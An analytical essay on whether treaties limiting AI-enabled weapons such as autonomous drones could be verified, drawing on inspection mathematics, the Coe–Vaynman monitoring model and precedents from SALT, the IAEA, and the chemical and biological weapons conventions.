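If a treaty forbids possession of a weapon, inspectors can look for it in depots. But a drone inspected in a depot may not have the software it would use in a war. A government could keep a forbidden version on a server and install it the night before an attack.

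Use leaves the most evidence, because there are victims, witnesses, videos and wreckage. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia got all their evidence about the drone's computer from the wreckage. Yet A News points out that public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack, and the attacker usually holds the records that could settle the matter. A rule on use also gives no warning, because outsiders can investigate only after an attack has happened.

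### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Some critics think drafters who worry about definitions and stages have misunderstood the subject. Michaela Dodge, a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, published a paper on AI arms control in July 2026. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons.

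Dodge and Hochberg take the basic method of arms control to be counting weapons and capping their number. They argue that this doesn't suit AI, which is a general-purpose capability. States compete over what it takes to produce AI, such as chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity, rather than by stockpiling units of it. A single model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design proteins in one day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". A treaty therefore has nothing to cap, because inspectors have nothing useful to count. Dodge and Hochberg add that China would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. They want the United States to act on its own, without a treaty, to deny its rivals advanced chips and other inputs.

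According to a note in the paper, Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the section's ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the authors. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, which is sound against a treaty that tried to cap "AI" as such. For example, counting a state's copies of a language model that can break into networks would reveal very little about what the state is doing with them.

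Other parts of the argument are weaker. The paper says the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 both make the category error. But it describes the United States as committed to winning a race and China as proposing international cooperation and a new organisation, neither of which is a cap on weapons. It also says inspections or ceilings could not work for computing power, while calling for strict controls on chip exports. These positions are compatible, because a seller can refuse to sell a chip without inspecting the buyer's data centre. Still, chips are physical objects, and the paper mentions that Singapore charged three men over the alleged diversion of servers containing restricted chips. Calling AI a general capability does not settle the practical question of whether anyone could track chips well enough for a treaty.

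A more basic reply is that arms control does not have to count anything. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers does not ban other lasers. A treaty could likewise regulate what a weapon does, or how soldiers use it, without limiting AI. The ICRC has proposed two rules of this kind. One would forbid the development and use of autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC reasons that a civilian bus carrying troops may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank is much less likely to have become a civilian object. The July draft contained neither rule.

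Nobody needs to define AI to apply these rules, and a state could own as many chips and models as it liked. The rules would not cover a model that drafts legal briefs unless someone made it part of a weapon. The category-error objection therefore does not apply to these rules.

But rules on functions and uses, such as what drones may attack, would not limit how many drones a state can build, so they would not stop the kind of build-up that frightens neighbours. A state could also cheat quickly, because it could do nearly all the work legally and then change only the software.

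Such a treaty would also cover fewer military uses of AI. Software that proposes targets would remain legal as long as a person decided on each attack, and so would language models that can break into computer networks. An army might gain more from choosing targets ten times faster than from removing the person who approves them. The competition over chips and engineers that concerns Dodge and Hochberg would continue. Many of the weapons McGinnis had in mind would also stay legal, including remotely piloted aircraft like the Predator.

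## How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

The more a treaty on AI weapons leaves legal, the less its parties can check from outside and the more they depend on inspectors. Each government then has to decide how little inspection of its rivals it can accept, given its doubts about them, and how much inspection of itself it will allow, given its fear of spying. No treaty is possible if governments require more inspection than they will allow.

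### Adequate and effective verification

Early on, the United States stopped trying to catch every violation. Beginning with the Nixon administration, officials in the 1970s asked only that verification of treaties with the Soviet Union be "adequate", meaning good enough to reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles would break a treaty but would hardly change the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

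The Reagan administration thought the "adequate" standard too lax. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the administration replaced it with a stricter test of "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection. Yet the definition of "effective" turned out to be much the same. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, gave it at hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. He said, as quoted in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect this in time to respond and deny it the benefit.

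In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director applied the test to the same treaty. The deputy director conceded that nobody could guarantee the Soviets had not hidden a missile, but argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. Without testing, trained troops or bases, hidden missiles would not be a militarily significant capability, so the treaty passed the test.

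In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a requirement that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This is sensible, since a state that repeatedly cheats a little may be testing what it can get away with. But inspectors must do much more to meet this requirement, because small violations are the hardest to detect.

None of these definitions settles what is significant. Fifty illegal drones would hardly matter to the United States but might matter a great deal to a country with one air base. Governments can also read the same record differently. SIPRI noted that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations gave excellent reports of Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

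### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

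Neither number came from a seismologist. In Daley's account, each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

If each inspection independently finds a violation with probability *p*, then *n* inspections find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an illustrative *p* of 0.1, three inspections find the violation 27 per cent of the time and seven find it 52 per cent. Even Washington's seven would therefore have given a cheat nearly even odds of escaping. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of detection would have needed 22 inspections.

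If *p* rises to 0.5, three inspections succeed 88 per cent of the time and seven succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Three good inspections are therefore much better than seven poor ones. Because procedures help determine *p*, the dispute over them may have mattered more than the dispute over the number of inspections.

Opponents of a ban argued that *p* was low because a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that the technique was real but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out and what would happen to a state caught trying it. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim,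 but it did not determine how much risk they should accept.

Some demands for inspection weren't sincere. President Nixon told his chief SALT negotiator to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the condition was unlikely to be accepted. SIPRI, which reports this, also suspected that American officials who called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable simply did not want one. A government that dislikes an AI weapons treaty could do the same, and would easily find real technical problems to cite.

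### False alarms

More inspections also produce more mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a treaty covers 200 sites and one of them is breaking it. A test for forbidden software raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time at a guilty site and 5 per cent of the time at an innocent one. Testing every site once would produce, on average, 0.9 alarms at the guilty site and about 10 at the 199 innocent sites, so only about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct. Most alarms would be false even though the test is fairly accurate, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones.

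Inspectors could run a second test of the same quality wherever the first raised an alarm. If the two tests were independent, a site that failed both would be guilty about 62 per cent of the time. But inspectors would miss the guilty site 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. The tests probably wouldn't be independent, because an odd but legal feature that set off a false alarm in the first might well do the same in the second.

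The United States once made a false accusation of this kind. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and in 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Analysts estimated the size of explosions from seismic waves, and Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, says their correction for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites was much too low. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped settle the matter, and the first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes that politics influenced the original finding.

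The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. According to the CIA's *SALT II*, the United States did not need evidence beyond reasonable doubt to suspect a violation. That standard is reasonable if the next step is to raise a question in a joint commission, but an alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time is dangerous if the next step is to abandon the treaty.

### Detecting a violation in time

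Breakout time is how long a cheating party needs to turn a violation into a military advantage. Verification protects the other parties only if they can detect the violation and respond within that time.

Between the world wars, shipyards typically built large warships in the open and took years over each one, so spies could report a new battleship while other navies still had time to react (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). Krass, who wrote SIPRI's 1985 study of verification, argued that a violation is useful only if it stays secret until the cheat is ready to use it, which meant that a cheating navy had to hide a battleship for years.

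The hypothetical government's 400 drones may attack only with an operator's approval. Suppose its crews can load software that removes the need for an operator in twelve hours. Inspectors who visit every thirty days would discover the change about fifteen days later on average, if they recognised it at all. Daily visits would usually be too slow as well. Even a sensor that reported the first altered drone immediately would leave the other side half a day to respond.

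The CIA's reassuring argument about hidden missiles does not apply to the drones either. Those missiles were useless without tests, trained troops and bases, all of which the missile treaty banned and American intelligence could detect. The drones already have bases and crews who legally fly them every week. Only the new software needs testing, and engineers can do some of that indoors.

A country planning to break out of the treaty probably can't do all its testing indoors, which gives inspectors something to look for. A general may not want to rely on software in a war if nobody has tried it in the field. If field trials take six months and outsiders can recognise them, breakout in effect takes six months rather than twelve hours. The treaty could also lengthen breakout by banning drones from carrying a processor powerful enough to recognise targets. Mechanics would then have to open and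 refit 400 aircraft. But a legal drone may need the same processor to find its way when an enemy jams its satellite navigation.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors see things that have nothing to do with the treaty, so states may not be able to accept as much inspection as the timing requires. A senator once suggested that Americans probably did not want communists running around their defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not particularly like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

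SIPRI, which reports the exchange, also describes President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, which the Soviet Union refused. Each superpower would have let the other's aircraft photograph its whole territory. The American government sincerely feared a surprise attack, and the flights could have eased that fear. But the United States also had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. It chiefly lacked accurate information about where to aim them, and the flights would have supplied that information.

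Coe and Vaynman built a theory of arms control around this problem. In their model, a host state can arm in secret and another state monitors it. A deal rewards the host for not arming, and the reward stops if the host breaks the deal and the other state finds out. In each period, cheating costs the host *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring reveals it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward. Let *G* be how much better off a newly armed host would be than one punished for cheating. The host will keep the deal if

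*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

where *δ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and everyone learns of the new weapons or because monitoring catches it first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

This rough example ignores *δ* and sets *S* to 10, *G* to 50 and *k* to 1. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch it at least a third of the time. The other side needs to watch more closely if a state can arm faster. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch cheating 88 per cent of the time.

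This gives a lower limit on monitoring. There is also an upper limit, because the monitoring state learns things it could use against the host. The more it sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the deal. The host foresees this and refuses to allow that much monitoring. A deal therefore needs a level of monitoring between the two limits, which is impossible if the lower limit is above the upper one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

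The model implies that if monitoring revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however quickly the host could arm, which complicates the rule about breakout time. The host could arm just as quickly without a treaty, and the other state would notice and respond at least as quickly with one. The other state would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save money in the meantime. By this reasoning, a treaty on drones could be worth having even though inspectors could not prevent an overnight breakout. But this holds only if the honest party keeps the defences it would have had without the treaty. A government that disbanded its air defence units because it trusted the treaty would be worse off than if it had never signed.

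The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because an honest host might be punished anyway. If one site in 200 is violating the treaty, even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean that most alarms are false, so the assumption matters more for a treaty covering many sites than for the model's two-state game.

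Their first historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction took place at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. This office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated the programmes would learn how to get past his bodyguards. Saddam had reason to fear this, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction to mean that he was hiding weapons.

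Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this problem. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a government that already wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade. There is strong evidence for the narrower claim that Iraq had a motive to keep inspectors out even when it had no weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because it feared looking weak. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that stocks of some war materials were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. If France saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

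The INF Treaty shows that the limit on how much inspection states will accept can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspection at far fewer places. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals' secrecy mostly protected them from embarrassment and that inspections would have little effect on the balance of power. The limit rose partly because negotiators found better procedures and partly because politicians changed their minds about the danger.

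The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That shows the cases are important, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused all of that spending. Three cases chosen by the theory's proponents can't show how often the problem is decisive, but they do show it operating in very different circumstances.

AI weapons look like poor candidates for arms control under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most intrusive where a weapon is small, where a state can deploy it quickly at many sites, or where it resembles something civilian. Many AI weapons fit all these descriptions. The evidence of compliance is also often a military secret. An inspector who reads a drone's software to confirm that it waits for an operator may also learn how the drone recognises tanks, and therefore how to disguise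 them.

### Inspecting without spying

An instrument that gives only a yes-or-no result can limit what inspectors learn. At the one Soviet missile factory that American inspectors monitored under the INF Treaty, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Even so, according to Hafemeister, the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray departing missiles for ten days in March 1990, until the Americans changed their procedures.

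A similar instrument for drones would examine the software and report only whether it was the permitted version. The host would need to be sure the instrument did not copy the software, and the inspectors would need to be sure the host had not tampered with the instrument. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose devices of this kind for large data centres, with both sides vetting them in advance. They think such devices could eventually work, but say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested. They also say that states could probably get round the technical measures until research makes substantial progress.

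Inspectors could also learn a secret by combining many small answers. If an instrument reported on each of the 400 drones every day, the other side would soon know which ones were in service and which base was preparing for something. Daley worries that a series of narrow reports from data centres could similarly reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to an adversary who later analyses the stored data with better AI. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

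Sampling reduces exposure in a simpler way. Suppose 40 of the 400 drones carry forbidden software and inspectors choose 20 at random. They have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 40, while the host keeps the other 380 drones closed. If only four drones carry the software, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. Sampling therefore tends to catch large violations and miss small ones, which meets the standard of adequate verification but not the requirement James Baker added to it. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise the forbidden software and that it is on the drones during the inspection, rather than stored on a server to be loaded later.

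The most ambitious proposal is Shulman's AI inspectors, which would have full access to a state's secrets and report only violations. They would automate an old idea, a neutral third party that sees everything and reveals only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that such a monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, states doubt that it will report what it finds, and fear that their adversary will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

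An AI inspector would have no nationality and nobody could bribe it, but its accusations would be hard to act on, even if both sides trusted its software and could keep it disconnected from every network while it worked. If it reported a violation and the host denied it, the other parties would want to see the evidence, because they know that alarms are often false. But the host would have let the machine in only on condition that the evidence stay secret. An AI inspector would be most useful if its report entitled human inspectors to make a limited visit, since they could find evidence that other governments might believe. The host would then have to admit human inspectors only when there was some reason for suspicion.

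Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Improved analysis detects more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state restricts what it provides. That leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand still more access. As a remedy, he suggests that experts from the states concerned test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. Seismologists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban.

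### After detection

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what happens after inspectors detect a violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, called this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control. Iklé's reason, quoted in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), was that "detecting violations is not enough", because only the political and military consequences determine whether the violator gains in the end.

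Suppose a cheat who escapes detection keeps the whole gain, while one who is caught gains nothing and suffers a penalty. With the 27 per cent chance of detection in the test-ban example, a cheat loses on average if the penalty is more than about 2.7 times the gain. With the example's 52 per cent chance, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain is enough. Severe penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection, but only if the cheat expects someone to impose them.

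The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes Iklé's warning that democratic governments might find it politically difficult to react effectively to violations. The record since then is mixed. George Perkovich and James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), agreed with a critic that verification had historically worked much better than enforcement. NIPP (2026), the hawkish institute that published Dodge and Hochberg's paper, says Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Another NIPP (2026) paper gives the example of New START, which Russia suspended in 2023, while the United States observed the treaty's limits until they expired in February 2026.

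Restraint is not always weakness, however. When Russia broke the INF Treaty, the American government considered building new missiles and withdrawing from arms control agreements. Several analysts objected that withdrawal would free Russia from every remaining limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The response was slow, though. American officials learned of the violation some time after 2010, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020).

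Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and military measures that go further. If a government made its drones autonomous, other states could publish what they know, though they may have little evidence that outsiders can check. They could impose trade sanctions or demand more inspections, which would take weeks at best. Going beyond restoration might mean bombing the drones' bases, and few governments would do that because of one alarm.

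A country might be able to restore the balance unusually quickly after a rival cheated. If it had similar drones, it could load autonomous software onto them in the same twelve hours, and a rival who knew this would have less to gain by cheating. But the country would need to have written and tested the software beforehand, which a rule on use would allow but a ban on development would not. The software would also let the country cheat first, and inspectors who found a tested copy on a government server could not tell whether it was meant for deterrence or for cheating.

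## What earlier treaties show about weapons that are hard to see

Long before AI, arms controllers had to tell legal activities from illegal ones that looked the same. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how much this has hindered treaties. Nearly all military technology also has civilian uses, yet states have limited a good deal of it by treaty. Civilian uses therefore can't explain why some attempts at arms control fail, so Vaynman and Volpe look for the explanation in two more specific properties.

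Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far military and civilian development overlap, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. Battleships are easy to tell from merchant ships, which have no heavy guns or armour. Military biotechnology is harder to tell from civilian work, partly because germs are microscopic.

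The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Nuclear technology is important but has few uses, so it scores low, while aircraft score high.

Both properties make it harder to balance transparency and secrecy. The other parties need more monitoring to catch a cheat if military and civilian uses look alike, and each inspection reveals more information unrelated to the treaty if the technology is widespread. For instance, inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones might also learn how the country would expand drone production in a war.

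### What the theory explains

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies as 29 cases, because some changed enough over time to count more than once.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2: long-range missiles since 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
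| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

They call the last row a "dead zone" for arms control.

The most persuasive cases are technologies that moved from one row to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States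 stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

Weapons in space became harder to identify. In the 1960s, American officials were confident that they would recognise a bomb in orbit, and they accepted a ban on such bombs without inspections. In the following decade, the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with other craft to repair or sabotage them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, the Soviets kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

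The same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while making little progress on anti-satellite weapons, so bad relations alone can't explain the difference. President Carter's officials were looking for a verifiable ban on these weapons, and they also concluded that verification would be extremely difficult. SIPRI's suspicion that American officials simply didn't want a ban may still be true of the Reagan administration.

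The evidence for a dead zone is thinner, since it rests on five cases, one of which is motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification is so poor. That is fair if the theory predicts which treaties states can verify, but less fair if it predicts which treaties they will sign, since states did sign this one.

### Where AI weapons fall

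Vaynman and Volpe predict from their theory that AI will fall in the dead zone, where efforts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges". They did not find this in their data, which excludes any technology that is only a component of a weapon or only improves one, such as a microprocessor. Most military AI fits that description. Excluding these technologies was reasonable, because states had little to gain from limiting most of them. No treaty limits them, so including them would have unfairly favored the theory.

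The data include drones, which also changed over time. Early military drones were easy to tell from civilian technology, but commercial competition made small drones cheap and common, and many military drones now look just like civilian ones. Large armed drones are still easy to recognise. However, Vaynman and Volpe ask only whether outsiders can tell military technology from civilian, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would need them to tell autonomous military drones from other military drones.

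Targeting software is hard to tell apart from civilian software. It can't be recognized by sight, it uses the same image-recognition methods as civilian products, and converting a civilian program may take little more than new training data. It also connects to sensors, maps and command networks, so an inspector who examined it thoroughly would learn a lot about how a country's army fights.

Large AI models are probably the worst case for integration, since a bank, a hospital and an intelligence service can all use the same model. Training one takes a large data centre, which outsiders may be able to see. They could tell from the building that someone was training a large model, but they would learn very little about what the model was for.

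The most useful precedents for drones are therefore treaties that separated two military versions of the same thing. The nuclear treaties did this repeatedly.

### Rules that make differences visible

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), limited each superpower to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with the limit falling to 2,250 in 1981. It set lower limits within that total for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Neither side admitted inspectors, but both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

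Some aircraft looked like heavy bombers but did other jobs. The Soviet Union, for example, used 31 Myasishchev bomber-type aircraft as tankers to refuel other planes. The treaty required such aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicated they could not carry out a bomber's mission. New paint would not have been enough, because a repainted bomber can still drop bombs. The other side also had to be able to verify the features with its national technical means. The Soviets had to give all 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

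Missiles were harder, because satellites could not show how many warheads were under a nose cone. The negotiators therefore relied on flight tests. Once either side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the type had also flown with only one. A similar rule applied to launchers. The treaty also counted every launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a multiple-warhead launcher, although the Soviets had said that some of them held single-warhead missiles.

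START I, signed in 1991, kept the idea, counting a new type of missile as carrying "the maximum number of reentry vehicles" (warheads) with which it had been flight-tested, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty* text.

Outsiders can't see what a particular missile carries, so these rules classify it by the history of its type, which outsiders can see. If there is doubt, the rules assume the higher number of warheads, so a state that wants its missiles counted as single-warhead missiles must never test that type with more than one.

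SALT II also covered early drones. If a state had tested or deployed any pilotless, guided aircraft to deliver weapons, all aircraft of that type counted as weapon carriers. Unarmed ones were exempt from the cruise missile rules only if they looked different from armed ones on the outside.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could borrow this approach. If a government tested one of its 400 drones attacking without an operator, all 400 would count as autonomous. The government could not claim that it had changed only a few, and inspectors would not have to open each drone. The fleet would use up part of the government's allowance if the treaty capped autonomous drones, but a ban would outlaw all 400 after one test, which would strongly deter governments from testing in the open.

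But the rule works for missiles because nobody can test a long-range missile indoors, whereas engineers can test targeting software there. "Type" is also harder to define for software, because a program tested on one drone may run on any other with a suitable processor, while a warhead system belongs to a particular missile. A strict treaty would have to count all of those drones as autonomous, including many that never attack without an operator, and armies would probably resist.

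Visible differences would also be hard to use, because they would have to remove a capability. A tanker without bombing equipment cannot bomb, but a bright yellow wing doesn't limit what software a drone can run. Leaving out the camera that the drone needs to find targets would remove a capability, but operators usually need that camera too.

Even large, visible objects caused disputes. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new silos among the alleged Soviet violations of SALT I, which had banned additional missile launchers. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control, and the United States eventually accepted this. SALT II never entered into force, though both sides largely kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986. By then the United States had accused the Soviet Union of encrypting missile-test data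 and developing a forbidden new missile.

### Nuclear inspectors and McGinnis's premise

The Non-Proliferation Treaty called for much closer inspection, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count it, weigh it, take samples and install seals and cameras. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted this partly because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about a country's armed forces.

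Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes the IAEA's inspection system and its record. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards have worked well at declared sites. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards. But they were not designed to find undeclared sites, and they missed secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Iraq came so close to a bomb before 1991 that governments gave the IAEA stronger powers, in agreements called Additional Protocols. These let inspectors visit almost any location and take samples to look for stray nuclear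 particles.

In a survey that ends in early 2023, Baker finds no major failure under the stronger system but calls it nearly untested. By his count, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under it, though Iran denies having one. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, after other governments had told them about at least some of the sites. The IAEA has no comparably thorough way of its own to find secret facilities.

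The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomacy then failed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. McGinnis cited North Korea and Iran as evidence that international institutions could not verify a nuclear prohibition, but North Korea is a poor example because verification had worked there before diplomacy failed.

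Iran is a better example, because it hid facilities from inspectors for years. McGinnis was right that inspectors in 2010 could easily miss a secret plant, especially in a country that had refused to give them the stronger powers. But no country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a non-nuclear member of the treaty. That record is evidence against the idea that verification was hopeless, although many members never wanted the bomb and would have held back without inspections.

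If he meant the abolition of all nuclear weapons, his premise is more plausible. The Soviet-American treaties mostly counted missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and inspectors have never had to confirm that a great power had no warheads in storage. South Africa gave up a small arsenal and helped the IAEA check afterwards, but inspections are easiest when the government wants them to succeed.

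McGinnis could be wrong about nuclear verification and still be right that AI weapons would be much harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because weapons-grade material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, and because both metals are relatively rare and give off radiation. No ingredient of targeting software has these properties.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

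Chemical weapons are closer to AI, because an enormous civilian industry makes many of the ingredients used in them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons completely but allows the industry to continue. Inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in total. They also visit chemical plants that handle substances on agreed lists. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. Governments had fewer military secrets to protect, because armies used chemical weapons only for narrow purposes.

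No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site in another country. The host cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment and restrict where inspectors go. A government that demanded an inspection would be publicly accusing another country and might have to reveal how it knew where to look. If inspectors arrived too late and found nothing, the accused country could claim that they had cleared it of wrongdoing.

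Cheating did occur. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. In both cases, the decisive evidence came from the weapon's use. Investigators can detect a nerve agent in victims and soil samples, but examining the victim of a drone strike doesn't show who or what chose the target.

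The convention's challenge inspections have never been used, which is a warning against relying on a similar right in a treaty on AI weapons. Inspecting drones would be even harder, because the host could replace their software before the inspectors arrived. But the convention has also shown that states can forbid one use of a huge civilian industry and still accept routine inspections of its factories. Inspectors there look for particular chemicals, which an instrument can identify. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to find something equally definite for inspectors to look for in software.

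### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention permits biological research for peaceful purposes and forbids weapons, but gives nobody the job of checking that members comply. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme,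 and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Tens of thousands of people worked on forbidden weapons for years while other governments were unable to prove it. This is the best historical evidence for McGinnis's pessimism, and better than either of the nuclear examples he chose. It shows that a government can hide a large weapons programme behind a civilian one when nobody has the right to inspect it.

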